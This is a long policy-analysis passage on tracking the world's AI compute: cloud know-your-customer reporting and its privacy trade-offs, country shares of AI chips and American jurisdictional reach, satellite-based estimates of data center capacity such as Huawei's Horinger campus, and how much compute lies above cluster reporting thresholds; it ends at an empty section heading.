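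Google has also joined such a chain. According to S&P Global (2026), its executives expected that using more of other companies' compute would reduce its cloud profits for a while. SpaceX has agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, probably worth about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. SpaceX knows that Google is paying, but it can't tell from the payment whether the chips run Gemini or serve a Google Cloud customer.

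Resale can also make the total look too large. Creative Strategies' *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* describes how one cluster can appear in the figures of four companies: the manufacturer that sold it, the neocloud that owns it, the hyperscaler that leases it and the AI lab that uses it. KYC reports would have the same problem. If CoreWeave reported renting 100,000 chips to Microsoft, and Microsoft reported renting the same chips to OpenAI, a regulator adding up the forms would count 200,000. To avoid this, the forms would have to list either the site or the amount of capacity that came from another provider.

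Some chip owners don't operate any machines. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects the same at Hyperion, a site Meta is planning. These investors receive payments under a contract but don't run the software that records how busy the chips are. If a law required chip owners to report, regulators could receive forms from investment funds that know only who their tenant is. If it required operators to report, Meta would be reporting on itself. A KYC rule for companies that sell cloud services might miss both the investors and Meta.

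A cloud provider can know less than usual in a "bare metal" rental, where the customer gets whole machines and installs all the software. The provider still controls the network and can measure power, but it may be unable to see what runs inside the machines. It can identify the customer as well as in other rentals, and the bill still sets an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done.

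### Privacy and trade secrets

The main objection to this is that customers trust cloud companies with their most valuable secrets. Someone who could see how many chips each developer was renting, and when, could, without reading any code, guess when a new model was due. Of the five leading developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, so a government database covering all five would be valuable to thieves.

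Foreign customers have further reasons to worry. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and a duty to report on customers in Europe could face similar legal challenges. Small cloud companies could also find it harder than hyperscalers to afford the paperwork, which might make the market more concentrated.

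Heim and colleagues reply that the few customers large enough to matter are companies, and privacy law mostly protects individuals. Providers could keep detailed records and hand them over only when they had good reason to suspect a violation or received a legal order. For general policy, governments could rely on totals that don't name customers. For customers abroad, providers could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information.

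Leaving out customers' names doesn't hide much when there are so few of them. Nvidia's annual report said that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concluded that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. CoreWeave's filings call its largest buyer only "Customer A", but it could still be identified as Microsoft. Customers are easier to identify when a rule focuses more narrowly on the largest ones.

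Totals would still help measure the visible share. If each large owner reported how much compute it rented out, used itself and rented from others, regulators could fill in most of the unknown half of the stock without learning any customer's name. The totals wouldn't replace KYC checks, because they wouldn't show what any particular customer was doing. The trade-secret objection to reporting them is weak, since Alphabet already tells investors roughly how much of its compute goes to its cloud business.

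## Which countries are the AI chips in?

A cloud company's records are useful to a regulator only if the regulator can make the company hand them over. That depends on which country the chips are in and where the company has its headquarters.

### Territory and nationality

Of the grounds on which international law lets a state claim authority, two matter most for data centers. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its own soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that governments usually rely on territory, but that a data center's operator can give its home government a legal "hook" into the data center, whichever country it is in. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to hand over data stored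 in other countries.

In practice the two principles give a government different powers. Counting the chips in a building requires going inside, and ordinarily only the host government can send an inspector without asking another state. The operator's home government can demand records from headquarters, wherever the building is. Washington could order Microsoft to list the customers of a data center in Dublin, for example, but it would need Ireland's agreement to inspect the machines. Even a demand for records can fail. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that laws covering infrastructure abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them.

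A country can have strong links to the AI supply chain through its companies but weak ones through its territory, or the reverse. The *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain but Swiss territory to only one. It links Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control on its own.

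### Country shares

One way to divide AI compute by country is to find individual clusters and add them up. Pilz and colleagues did this from public sources and found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in their dataset in 2025, and China 15%. The UK, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

Epoch AI, which publishes the dataset, records each cluster's country, owner, chips and power, and labels how certain the entry is. Many entries for planned clusters are based on little evidence. When the French company Sesterce announced power and chip numbers that didn't match, Epoch AI used the power figure to estimate the chip count. A rumored Meta campus and an Oracle cluster that may never be built have the same coordinates in the middle of Kansas, which look like a placeholder. Such coordinates are precise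 enough for a national total, but an inspector couldn't use them to find a site.

The dataset assigns each cluster to the country it is located in, regardless of who runs it. Its largest planned entry is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build and operate with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus will have 20 million H100e, as much as the world had at the end of 2025. If it opens, the dataset will count all of it under the United Arab Emirates, though American law might apply to much of it through the operators.

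The dataset's larger weakness is that its clusters aren't a random sample of the world's compute. A country's share of the dataset depends on how much its companies and government publish as well as on what they have built.

Customs records avoid some of this problem. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most of them cross a border on the way to their buyers and leave a trade record. In October 2026, Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of the chips China makes for itself to work out where compute has gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

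The same report puts China's share at 18% if one counts chips instead of computing power. Together the two figures give the relative strength of an average Chinese chip:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

The average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, because export controls keep the best chips out and Chinese buyers rely on weaker ones. Counting chips alone therefore makes China's share of AI compute look almost twice as large as it is.

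Customs records show which country a shipment entered, but not which building it went to or, usually, who the final user is. They also miss chips that later leave that country without a proper declaration, such as those smuggled into China through third countries.

### Counting cloud regions

Cloud companies tell customers where they can rent machines, because customers have to choose a "cloud region", a group of linked data centers in one area. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer menus of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to see which regions offered certain Nvidia chips. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips.

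| Regions offering | World | US | China | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed chip | 101 | 22 | 27 | 22% | 27% |
| V100 (launched 2017) | 81 | 17 | 19 | 21% | 23% |
| A100 (2020) | 48 | 18 | 9 | 38% | 19% |
| H100 (2023) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 89% | 0% |

China has the most regions in the first row, and the United States has nearly all of those in the last. The only H100 region outside the United States was in the Netherlands. Both rows count regions rather than compute, so a region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with fifty thousand. The researchers asked ten experts, including people at the cloud companies, how many chips each region held, but none would or could give a number. The companies treat those figures as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably hold more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so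 counting chips would probably widen the American lead.

The census also leaves out Google's own TPUs, smaller cloud companies, and the compute that companies such as Meta keep for themselves. But it shows better than the other maps how many governments have any public cloud AI compute on their soil to regulate. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North" and countries with only older chips, more useful for running models, the "Compute South". They call countries with neither "Compute Deserts". Most countries are in this last group, and their governments can't use local cloud data centers as a point of control.

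The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* extends the method to nine providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. In the 2023 data, 13 member countries had cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, and four more had only the kind suited to running them. The OECD concedes that the method shows where a type of chip is available but not how many there are. It prefers the method because the data are public, cheap to collect and easy to check. It also plans to automate the collection, which would give governments regular updates that one-off studies can't provide.

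### Who runs the data centers outside the United States?

Richardson and colleagues studied who operates data centers outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 of them. They counted a company as a project's operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only financed the project or supplied its hardware.

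American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, so the average American-operated project was worth about four times as much as the average of the rest. Among projects reported to involve AI, American companies operated 27% of projects and 56% of the value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of the value. The estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value comes from adding the American and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese share belongs to Chinese companies working in China, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

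To estimate how far American authority could reach, the authors combined their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

Using the 56% figure for AI projects gives 80%. The first term is based on territory and the second on the operators' nationality, so for compute counted in the second term, Washington has a claim on records but no right of entry.

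The biggest gap in the data is that 36% of the investment value has no known operator, perhaps because many planned projects hadn't announced one. If American companies turned out to run all of it, the reach would be:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.84) ≈ 93%

An error in the other direction comes from China, where little of the compute is likely to have American operators, and which the authors acknowledge is poorly covered. If a tenth of the world's capacity is in China and out of American companies' hands, the estimate falls:

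0.54 + (0.36 × 0.48) ≈ 71%

Synergy's 54% is also a share of hyperscale data centers in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States than ordinary servers are. Using the customs figures for AI compute instead (72% in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere) gives:

0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) ≈ 82%

As a check, Epoch AI's ownership data show that the five American hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and smaller American companies must have owned some more. Since less than 72% of the compute was in the United States by then, American companies must have held at least 6% of the world's compute, or about 1.2 million H100e, in other countries. Either percentage could be off by several points, so 1.2 million is a rough estimate. But the two methods use different data, and both suggest that American law could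 reach around four-fifths of the world's AI compute through either the site or the company that owns the chips.

Richardson and colleagues used investment value as a stand-in for compute because few projects publish their chip counts, but they acknowledge that it is a rough one. A dollar spent on a data center may pay for land, a building, ordinary servers or AI chips, and large buyers get discounts. Some chips also deliver more compute per dollar than others. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Huawei's Horinger site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or about $79,000 per H100e. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B200, an H100e costs $13,000 to $17,000 before the building, power equipment and networking. Those extras would have to cost about four times as much as the chips to explain the gap. Counting dollars would therefore overstate the compute at a site full of Huawei chips.

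The search method may also have led the sample to understate the role of American hyperscalers. The researchers first asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that favors government-backed projects over the routine expansion that American hyperscalers mostly do abroad. They reviewed the results by hand but ran further searches only where the tool gave no clear answer. Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, and if the stock has reached about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than 85% of it was sold after the data was collected.

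Where AI projects have no American operator, Washington would mostly have to rely on export controls or diplomacy. Richardson and colleagues found that more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. But all the AI projects that disclosed their chips used American designs, so export rules could still affect what their owners buy next.

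### China by different measures

China's share of the world's AI compute ranges from about 5% to 18%, depending on what one counts.

| What counts as China's | Share |
|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies made or officially bought, end of 2025 | 5.5% |
| The same, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips | 9% |
| Compute that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production data | About 10% |
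| Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad included, as ChinaTalk counts | 14% |
| Known clusters on Chinese territory, May 2025 | 15% |
| Number of chips, whatever their speed | 18% |

The ownership and clusters figures differ for several reasons. Ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which are in China and may be in its clusters. The figures also have different dates, and China's share was falling. But the main reason is probably uneven coverage. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese clusters in the dataset as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some systems. That should make China's share too low. But the dataset also covers American compute poorly, especially Google's chips, which can raise China's apparent share. China's compute was 20% of America's in the clusters data and is about 14% in the customs data. If the customs ratio had also held in May 2025,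 the dataset would have covered Chinese clusters about 1.4 times as completely as American ones.

The Chinese government publishes its own totals, in units that are easy to misread. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports a figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, from a Chinese industry conference. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, and this figure refers to 16-bit numbers. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of that year. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives:

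788 × 10^18 ÷ (0.9895 × 10^15) ≈ 796,000 H100s

1,037 × 10^18 ÷ (0.9895 × 10^15) ≈ 1,048,000 H100s

The second result is close to the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies' production and official purchases. This agreement makes both figures slightly more credible, though one is a forecast and nobody outside China knows how officials treat smuggled or idle chips. Mistaking the unit for 8-bit operations would halve the estimate of China's compute.

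Tao cites the official figure alongside the 15% share from the clusters data, but the two are inconsistent. If 796,000 H100s were 15% of the world's compute, the world would have had 5.3 million in June 2025. Epoch AI's sales data already show 9.6 million that March.

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a second official figure, China's target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers. Under the clusters dataset's rule that chips run at half speed on 32-bit numbers, this would equal 600 EFLOPS at 16 bits. Comparing 300 directly with 788 would wrongly suggest that China had more than doubled its target. The two figures also may not cover the same machines. The target is for all national computing capacity, which in 2023 included 633 large data centers, many of which presumably ran ordinary servers, as well as 60 "intelligent computing" centers.

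### What satellites found at Horinger

Outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without anyone's cooperation. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger campus from satellite pictures and public documents. The pictures show villages being demolished and three zones of buildings going up. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of the campus is for AI.

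In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI checks satellite images for signs of use, since a finished building may not be running yet. Spinning fans on a cooling tower leave colored smears in the images, and vapor above a tower means that it is removing heat. In March 2026 there seemed to be vapor over Building 1, while Building 4 had none and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1. By May the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI estimates each building's power mainly from its cooling equipment, then converts power into compute using the efficiency of the Huawei chips available at the time.

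| Date | Running compute (H100e) | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 megawatts |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 megawatts |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 megawatts |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 104,000 | 216 megawatts |
| Early 2028 (projection) | 141,000 | 351 megawatts |

Horinger did not pass the old American cluster threshold of about 50,500 H100s until the summer of 2026. The estimate that it has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity fits an earlier version of Epoch AI's data center list, which put Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI has since raised that figure to 1.475 million, which lowers the ratio to 5.5%.

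Horinger uses 14% as much power as Colossus 2, so it gets far less computing out of each megawatt:

Horinger: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 megawatts ≈ 476 per megawatt

Colossus 2: 1,475,000 H100e ÷ 1,246 megawatts ≈ 1,184 per megawatt

Anyone who converted a Chinese site's electricity use into compute at the American rate would overestimate it about two and a half times.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger known campus than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, possibly owns and uses it. The campus has less than a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2. But a few big sites can't represent the country. At the end of 2025, Horinger's only working AI building held less than 2% of the compute that Chinese companies had officially acquired. Only three of the 86 sites in one edition of Epoch AI's map were Chinese. Globaia's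 *The Build-out* attributes this to what open sources can verify and warns against reading the map as a picture of where companies are building.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use chips in other people's countries. Beijing has told domestic technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, which gives them another reason to look abroad. The methods disagree about where such chips belong. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips from an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia:

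| Method | What decides the country | Where it puts the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters dataset | Location of the site | Malaysia |
| Customs records | Country the chips were shipped to | Malaysia |
| Cloud-region census | Location of the region | Malaysia |
| 775-project study | Headquarters of the operator | United States |
| Chip ownership data | Headquarters of the owner | United States |
| ChinaTalk's count | User | China |

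All six answers are correct by their own definitions, and each matters to a different authority. For example, Malaysia can inspect the building, while the United States can demand the customer's name from the operator. Only the last row helps show how much compute Chinese developers have for training models, and it is the hardest to fill in because rental contracts are rarely public. If the Chinese company had instead bought the chips and installed them in its own Malaysian data center, the fourth and fifth rows would change to China, and the United States would lose the leverage it has through the operator.

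ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud compute available to China at about one million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million would be about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026, enough to affect the comparison when added to the roughly 10% inside China. The forecast predates the American rule that requires a license for chips in data centers serving Chinese customers, so the 2027 figure may be too high. Some of the compute may instead move to operators that don't apply for licenses. It would still be in Malaysia by every territorial count, but Washington would have more trouble tracing it to its users.

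## How much sits in known sites and in large clusters?

A rule that makes owners report large clusters applies to each site separately, so company and national totals can't show how much compute it would reach. Two public datasets list individual sites. Pilz and colleagues compiled the first, which covers GPU clusters, from what owners and journalists had published by early 2025. Epoch AI launched the second, which covers AI data centers, in November 2025. Its researchers measure each site from outside, as they did at Horinger. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power capacity of the computing equipment alone.

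### Finding a site

To build the GPU clusters dataset, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and used GPT-4o to extract cluster names from the articles. They added entries from public lists of supercomputers and from GPU rental marketplaces, then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location by hand. They left out any system with less than 1% of the computing power of the leading cluster at the time. For systems built after 2024, Epoch AI uses a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100s, a fiftieth of the old US reporting threshold.

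This method finds small clusters, but only if somebody has written about them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but none of the H20s that Nvidia made for China. They found 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Chipmakers that sell to many customers like to advertise successful projects, but Google gains little by publicizing machines that only it uses. Hyperscalers may also announce their biggest clusters and keep quiet about the rest.

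Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the public version of its data hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so that owners don't react by taking the information down. A regulator reading the public data learns that these clusters exist but not which ones they are.

The AI data centers project also begins with news, social media and commercial databases, but its researchers then look for the buildings themselves. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found buildings that resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While studying a Meta campus in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

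A large AI data center looks much like a warehouse from above, but three features together distinguish it. It has cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of diesel generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies the cooling as the hardest feature to hide, because the chips would overheat without it.

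Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting fans requires commercial images at about 30 centimeters per pixel. Small details can show whether a building is running, as at Horinger. In December 2025, some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei site in northern China had snow in their fan openings. Running chillers would have melted it, so Epoch AI waited before counting those buildings.

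Satellites can't find every AI cluster. The smallest site in the September 2026 edition of the database is a cluster of about 12,400 Nvidia chips that xAI runs in part of a shared building in Atlanta. Other tenants use the same cooling, so researchers can infer little about xAI's cluster from the fans. They know the chip count because xAI filed documents with a county development authority, and Business Insider reported on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that nobody should rely on permits and company statements alone, and that satellites provide an independent check on them. For small sites, however, such documents may be the only evidence available.

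### From fans to chips

Epoch AI turns a picture into an amount of compute in three steps. It first estimates how much heat the cooling units can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For cooling towers the main inputs are the number and size of the fans. It then works out the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

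The overhead accounts for the heat from lights and power supplies, which puts the cooling capacity between the IT power and the power of the whole site. Finally, the researchers divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, to estimate the number of chips. If they don't know which chips the site holds, they assume the ones its owner was buying about a quarter before it opened.

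One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversions, three gallons per minute make one cooling ton, and a ton is 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tons

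48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit can be used to check only the cooling. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's total power at its peak is 1.2 times its IT power, so the building's IT power could be from 175 to 210.5 megawatts. The type of chip affects the estimate of the building's compute even more. If the building held only TPUv7s, at about 1,700 watts each, it would have between 237,000 and 285,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's figures from June 2026, the entire Omaha site has 140,000 H100e, presumably because Google opened it in 2024 and filled much of it with older TPUs.

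Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power across all its sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that estimate. This range makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch had tuned it using some of the same cases. In theory, the same cooling unit can remove from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

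The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment in the images. The researchers took the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The cooling model can't measure Amazon's standard data centers at all because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

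Having several sources helps when estimating a site's power. For one building at the Abilene campus in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Backup generators are a weaker guide than they used to be, because some of the largest new sites have far too few to run at full power.

Even a correct power figure leaves a site's chips uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, shows that on November 6, 2026 the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site was cut from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power went only from 199 to 197 megawatts. The new estimate replaced most of the newer Huawei chips with older ones and Nvidia H20s. The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site fell further, from about 130,000 H100e in June to 32,000 in September. The September entry lists 213,000 H20s, each worth about 0.15 of an H100.

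### How coverage has grown

Coverage is the share of the world's compute that a dataset captures. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the compute at its known sites by the compute that chipmakers had sold some months earlier, to allow for installation. For the end of March 2026, with a lag of three months:

5.2 million H100e at known sites ÷ 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025 ≈ 26%

| Date | Dataset | Sites or clusters | Estimated coverage |
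|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPU clusters | About 470 | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | AI data centers | 13, all in the United States | About 15% |
| March 2026 | AI data centers | 56 by June, some not yet running | 26% |
| September 2026 | AI data centers | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | AI data centers | 99 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The figures come from slightly different calculations. Pilz and colleagues had no single world total to divide by, so they compared their clusters with several estimates. On average, the clusters covered an estimated 11% of chip production, 15% of the chips that eight companies owned, and 10–20% of all the compute in China. Pilz and colleagues also matched about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a cluster. This share was higher because developers tend to publicize the clusters behind their best models. The November 2025 figure divides 2.5 million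 H100e by the 15 million that customers had received, without adjusting for chips not yet installed.

Most of the gain since March came from finding sites rather than from building at sites Epoch AI already knew about. If the sites on the June list had kept to its schedule, they would have held about 9.8 million H100e on September 1. The September database, which Globaia (2026) has republished, listed 13.9 million, so new entries and revisions account for about 4 million. The database then grew more slowly, adding 13 sites and two points of coverage between September and the start of December. The world's compute grows by about 27% a quarter, so the database has to grow as fast to maintain its coverage.

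The 46% is a share of running chips. At September's average of 1,051 H100e per megawatt, the 99 sites hold about 16.5 million H100e, which implies about 36 million running worldwide. That falls within the 32 to 41 million estimated from sales for the end of the year, though both figures rely on the same sales data. The known sites hold only about a third of all chips sold, perhaps 52 million by the end of 2026.

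### Why the interval is so wide

Nearly every site estimate could be wrong by 40% or 50%, but this explains little of the range from 30% to 79%, because independent errors mostly cancel in a sum. If each site on the June list had an independent error that stayed within a factor of 1.5 four times out of five, the total would be within about 11% of the truth nine times out of ten, giving an interval of roughly 41% to 51%.

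The rest must come from errors that affect many sites together, or from the world total. One source is the installation lag: for March 2026, the sites would have covered about 20% of the compute sold with no lag, and about 33% with a six-month lag. The estimates of chip sales also have wide intervals. Wrong assumptions about chip types could push the estimates for many sites in the same direction, particularly Google's, because Epoch AI rarely knows which TPUs they contain.

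Coverage at either end of Epoch AI's interval would probably require large errors in the site estimates as well as in the world total. If the known sites held exactly 16.5 million H100e, 30% coverage would mean that 55 million were running worldwide, more than chipmakers had probably sold. At 79%, only 21 million would be running, barely more than had been sold a year earlier. Coverage between about 35% and 60% therefore seems more likely than the published interval suggests, but Epoch AI's range is safer for planning policy.

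There is also some risk of circular reasoning. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips, and part of its estimate of Amazon's, on their data centers, but it also uses its estimates of who owns which chips to guess what is inside data centers. Epoch says it avoids the circularity by using only the ownership data that doesn't depend on the sites.

### The compute above a reporting threshold

The American cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 50,500 H100s at eight-bit precision. To compare it with what a satellite can show, it has to be a number of megawatts. For Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, Epoch AI used about 865 H100e per megawatt:

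50,500 ÷ 865 ≈ 58 megawatts of computing equipment

This is a middling value, and the chips can move it a long way in either direction.

| Site | Main chips | H100e per megawatt | Megawatts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | Google TPUv7 | 1,395 | 36 |
| Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,237 | 41 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 789 | 64 |
| xAI in Atlanta | Nvidia H100 | 662 | 76 |
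| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 476 | 106 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 189 | 268 |

Zhangbei is below the threshold with 169 megawatts of computing equipment, while a building at Abilene would roughly reach it with a quarter of that power.

The threshold also falls in the size range that the database covers worst. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the usual bar for inclusion at roughly 100 megawatts on completion, with a lower bar outside the United States. Epoch AI warns that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a lot of compute. An American site of 60 to 100 megawatts would have been large enough to report under the old proposal, but Epoch AI doesn't systematically look for sites that size.

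Adding up the known sites above the threshold gives a lower bound. Of the 86 sites in September, only five will still be below 50,500 H100e when they are complete:

- xAI's cluster in Atlanta, with 11,000
- Alibaba Zhangbei, with 32,000
- CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, with 32,000
- a Microsoft site in San Antonio, with 45,000
- Southgate in Melbourne, with 46,000

Together they have about 167,000 H100e. Four more sites on the June list had probably not yet passed the threshold, and they held a similar amount. That leaves about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million H100e, or 98%, at sites above the threshold. If that share is the same in December, these sites hold at least 45% of the world's running compute.

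Estimation errors for sites near the threshold hardly affect the total. On the June list, only eight running sites were within a factor of 1.4 of the threshold, and they held 5% of the compute. But such an error can determine whether an individual owner's site is over the threshold. CoreWeave's site in Norway has an estimated 50,773 H100e, about half a percent above it. Southgate, which already has more cooling than its announced chips need, would cross it with another 1,600 B300s.

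The June list also shows how site sizes are distributed. The totals below leave out a test entry in its data table that repeats the figures for Omaha. The list predates the revision to Zhangbei.

| Size of site (H100e) | Running sites | Compute (H100e) | Share of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | 4 | 2.5 million | 33% |
| 250,000 to 500,000 | 5 | 1.7 million | 22% |
| 100,000 to 250,000 | 16 | 2.6 million | 34% |
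| 50,500 to 100,000 | 9 | 0.7 million | 9% |
| Less than 50,500 | 5 | 0.2 million | 3% |

Most of the known compute is at sites far above the threshold. The table lists few small sites partly because Epoch AI has looked hardest for the largest ones, so there must be many more small sites than it shows. Its list of the largest sites is probably close to complete, since the researchers think few sites can be larger than the ones they have found. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100e. The five largest sites together hold about 4.9 million, or about 13% of the world's running compute. A threshold of 50,500 H100e was more than half the size of the largest known site in August 2024 and is about 3% of the size of the largest now.

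### Lower thresholds and unseen sites

Lowering the threshold hardly changes the lower bound, which rises from 45% to 46% and then stays there. All 86 sites from September are above 10^19 operations per second (about 5,050 H100e), so lowering the threshold to 10^18 (505 H100e) adds no more sites. The true share must rise much more, because lower thresholds include clusters that the database leaves out.

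How much more depends on the sizes of the sites nobody has listed, which can only be guessed. One simple assumption is that they are all smaller than 100 megawatts and that every doubling in size contains equally many of them, so that there are as many between 50 and 100 megawatts as between 25 and 50. If their chips are equally efficient, the share of their power in sites above m megawatts is then:

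(100 − m) ÷ 100

At 58 megawatts, this puts 42% of the unlisted compute above the threshold. With 46% coverage, and 98% of the listed compute above it, the world share is:

(0.46 × 0.98) + (0.54 × 0.42) ≈ 68%

| Threshold (operations per second) | H100e at eight-bit precision | Megawatts | Lower bound from known sites | With the assumed unlisted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 50,500 | 58 | 45% | 68% |
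| 10^19 | 5,050 | 5.8 | 46% | 97% |
| 10^18 | 505 | 0.58 | 46% | More than 99% |

If coverage is 30%, the first figure in the last column drops to 58%, and if coverage is 79%, it rises to 86%. So about two-thirds of the world's running compute is probably in sites above the old American threshold, and the share is unlikely to be below half.

The weakest part of the assumption looks to be the number of sites it implies. If the 46% coverage figure is right, about 19 million H100e are at sites Epoch AI hasn't listed. Housing them would take more than 180 sites even if each had close to 100 megawatts, and several times as many if the sizes were more evenly spread. Some of the unlisted compute must therefore be at larger sites, and Amazon's plain buildings are the obvious candidates. That would raise the share of compute at sites above the threshold to more than 68%.

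The figures for the two lower thresholds are probably a little too high, since some chips sit in company offices and university labs in groups too small to meet them. But Pilz and colleagues expected the vast majority of AI chips to be in clusters large enough for their dataset, which had a minimum of about 2,000 H100e at the time. That is consistent with a share well above 90% at 10^18.

The choice of precision matters less here than it does for a single owner. If the threshold counts sixteen-bit operations, it equals about 101,000 H100s, and sites above it held 89% of the compute on the June list instead of 97%. The lower bound for the world would fall from 45% to about 41%.

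### What counts as one cluster

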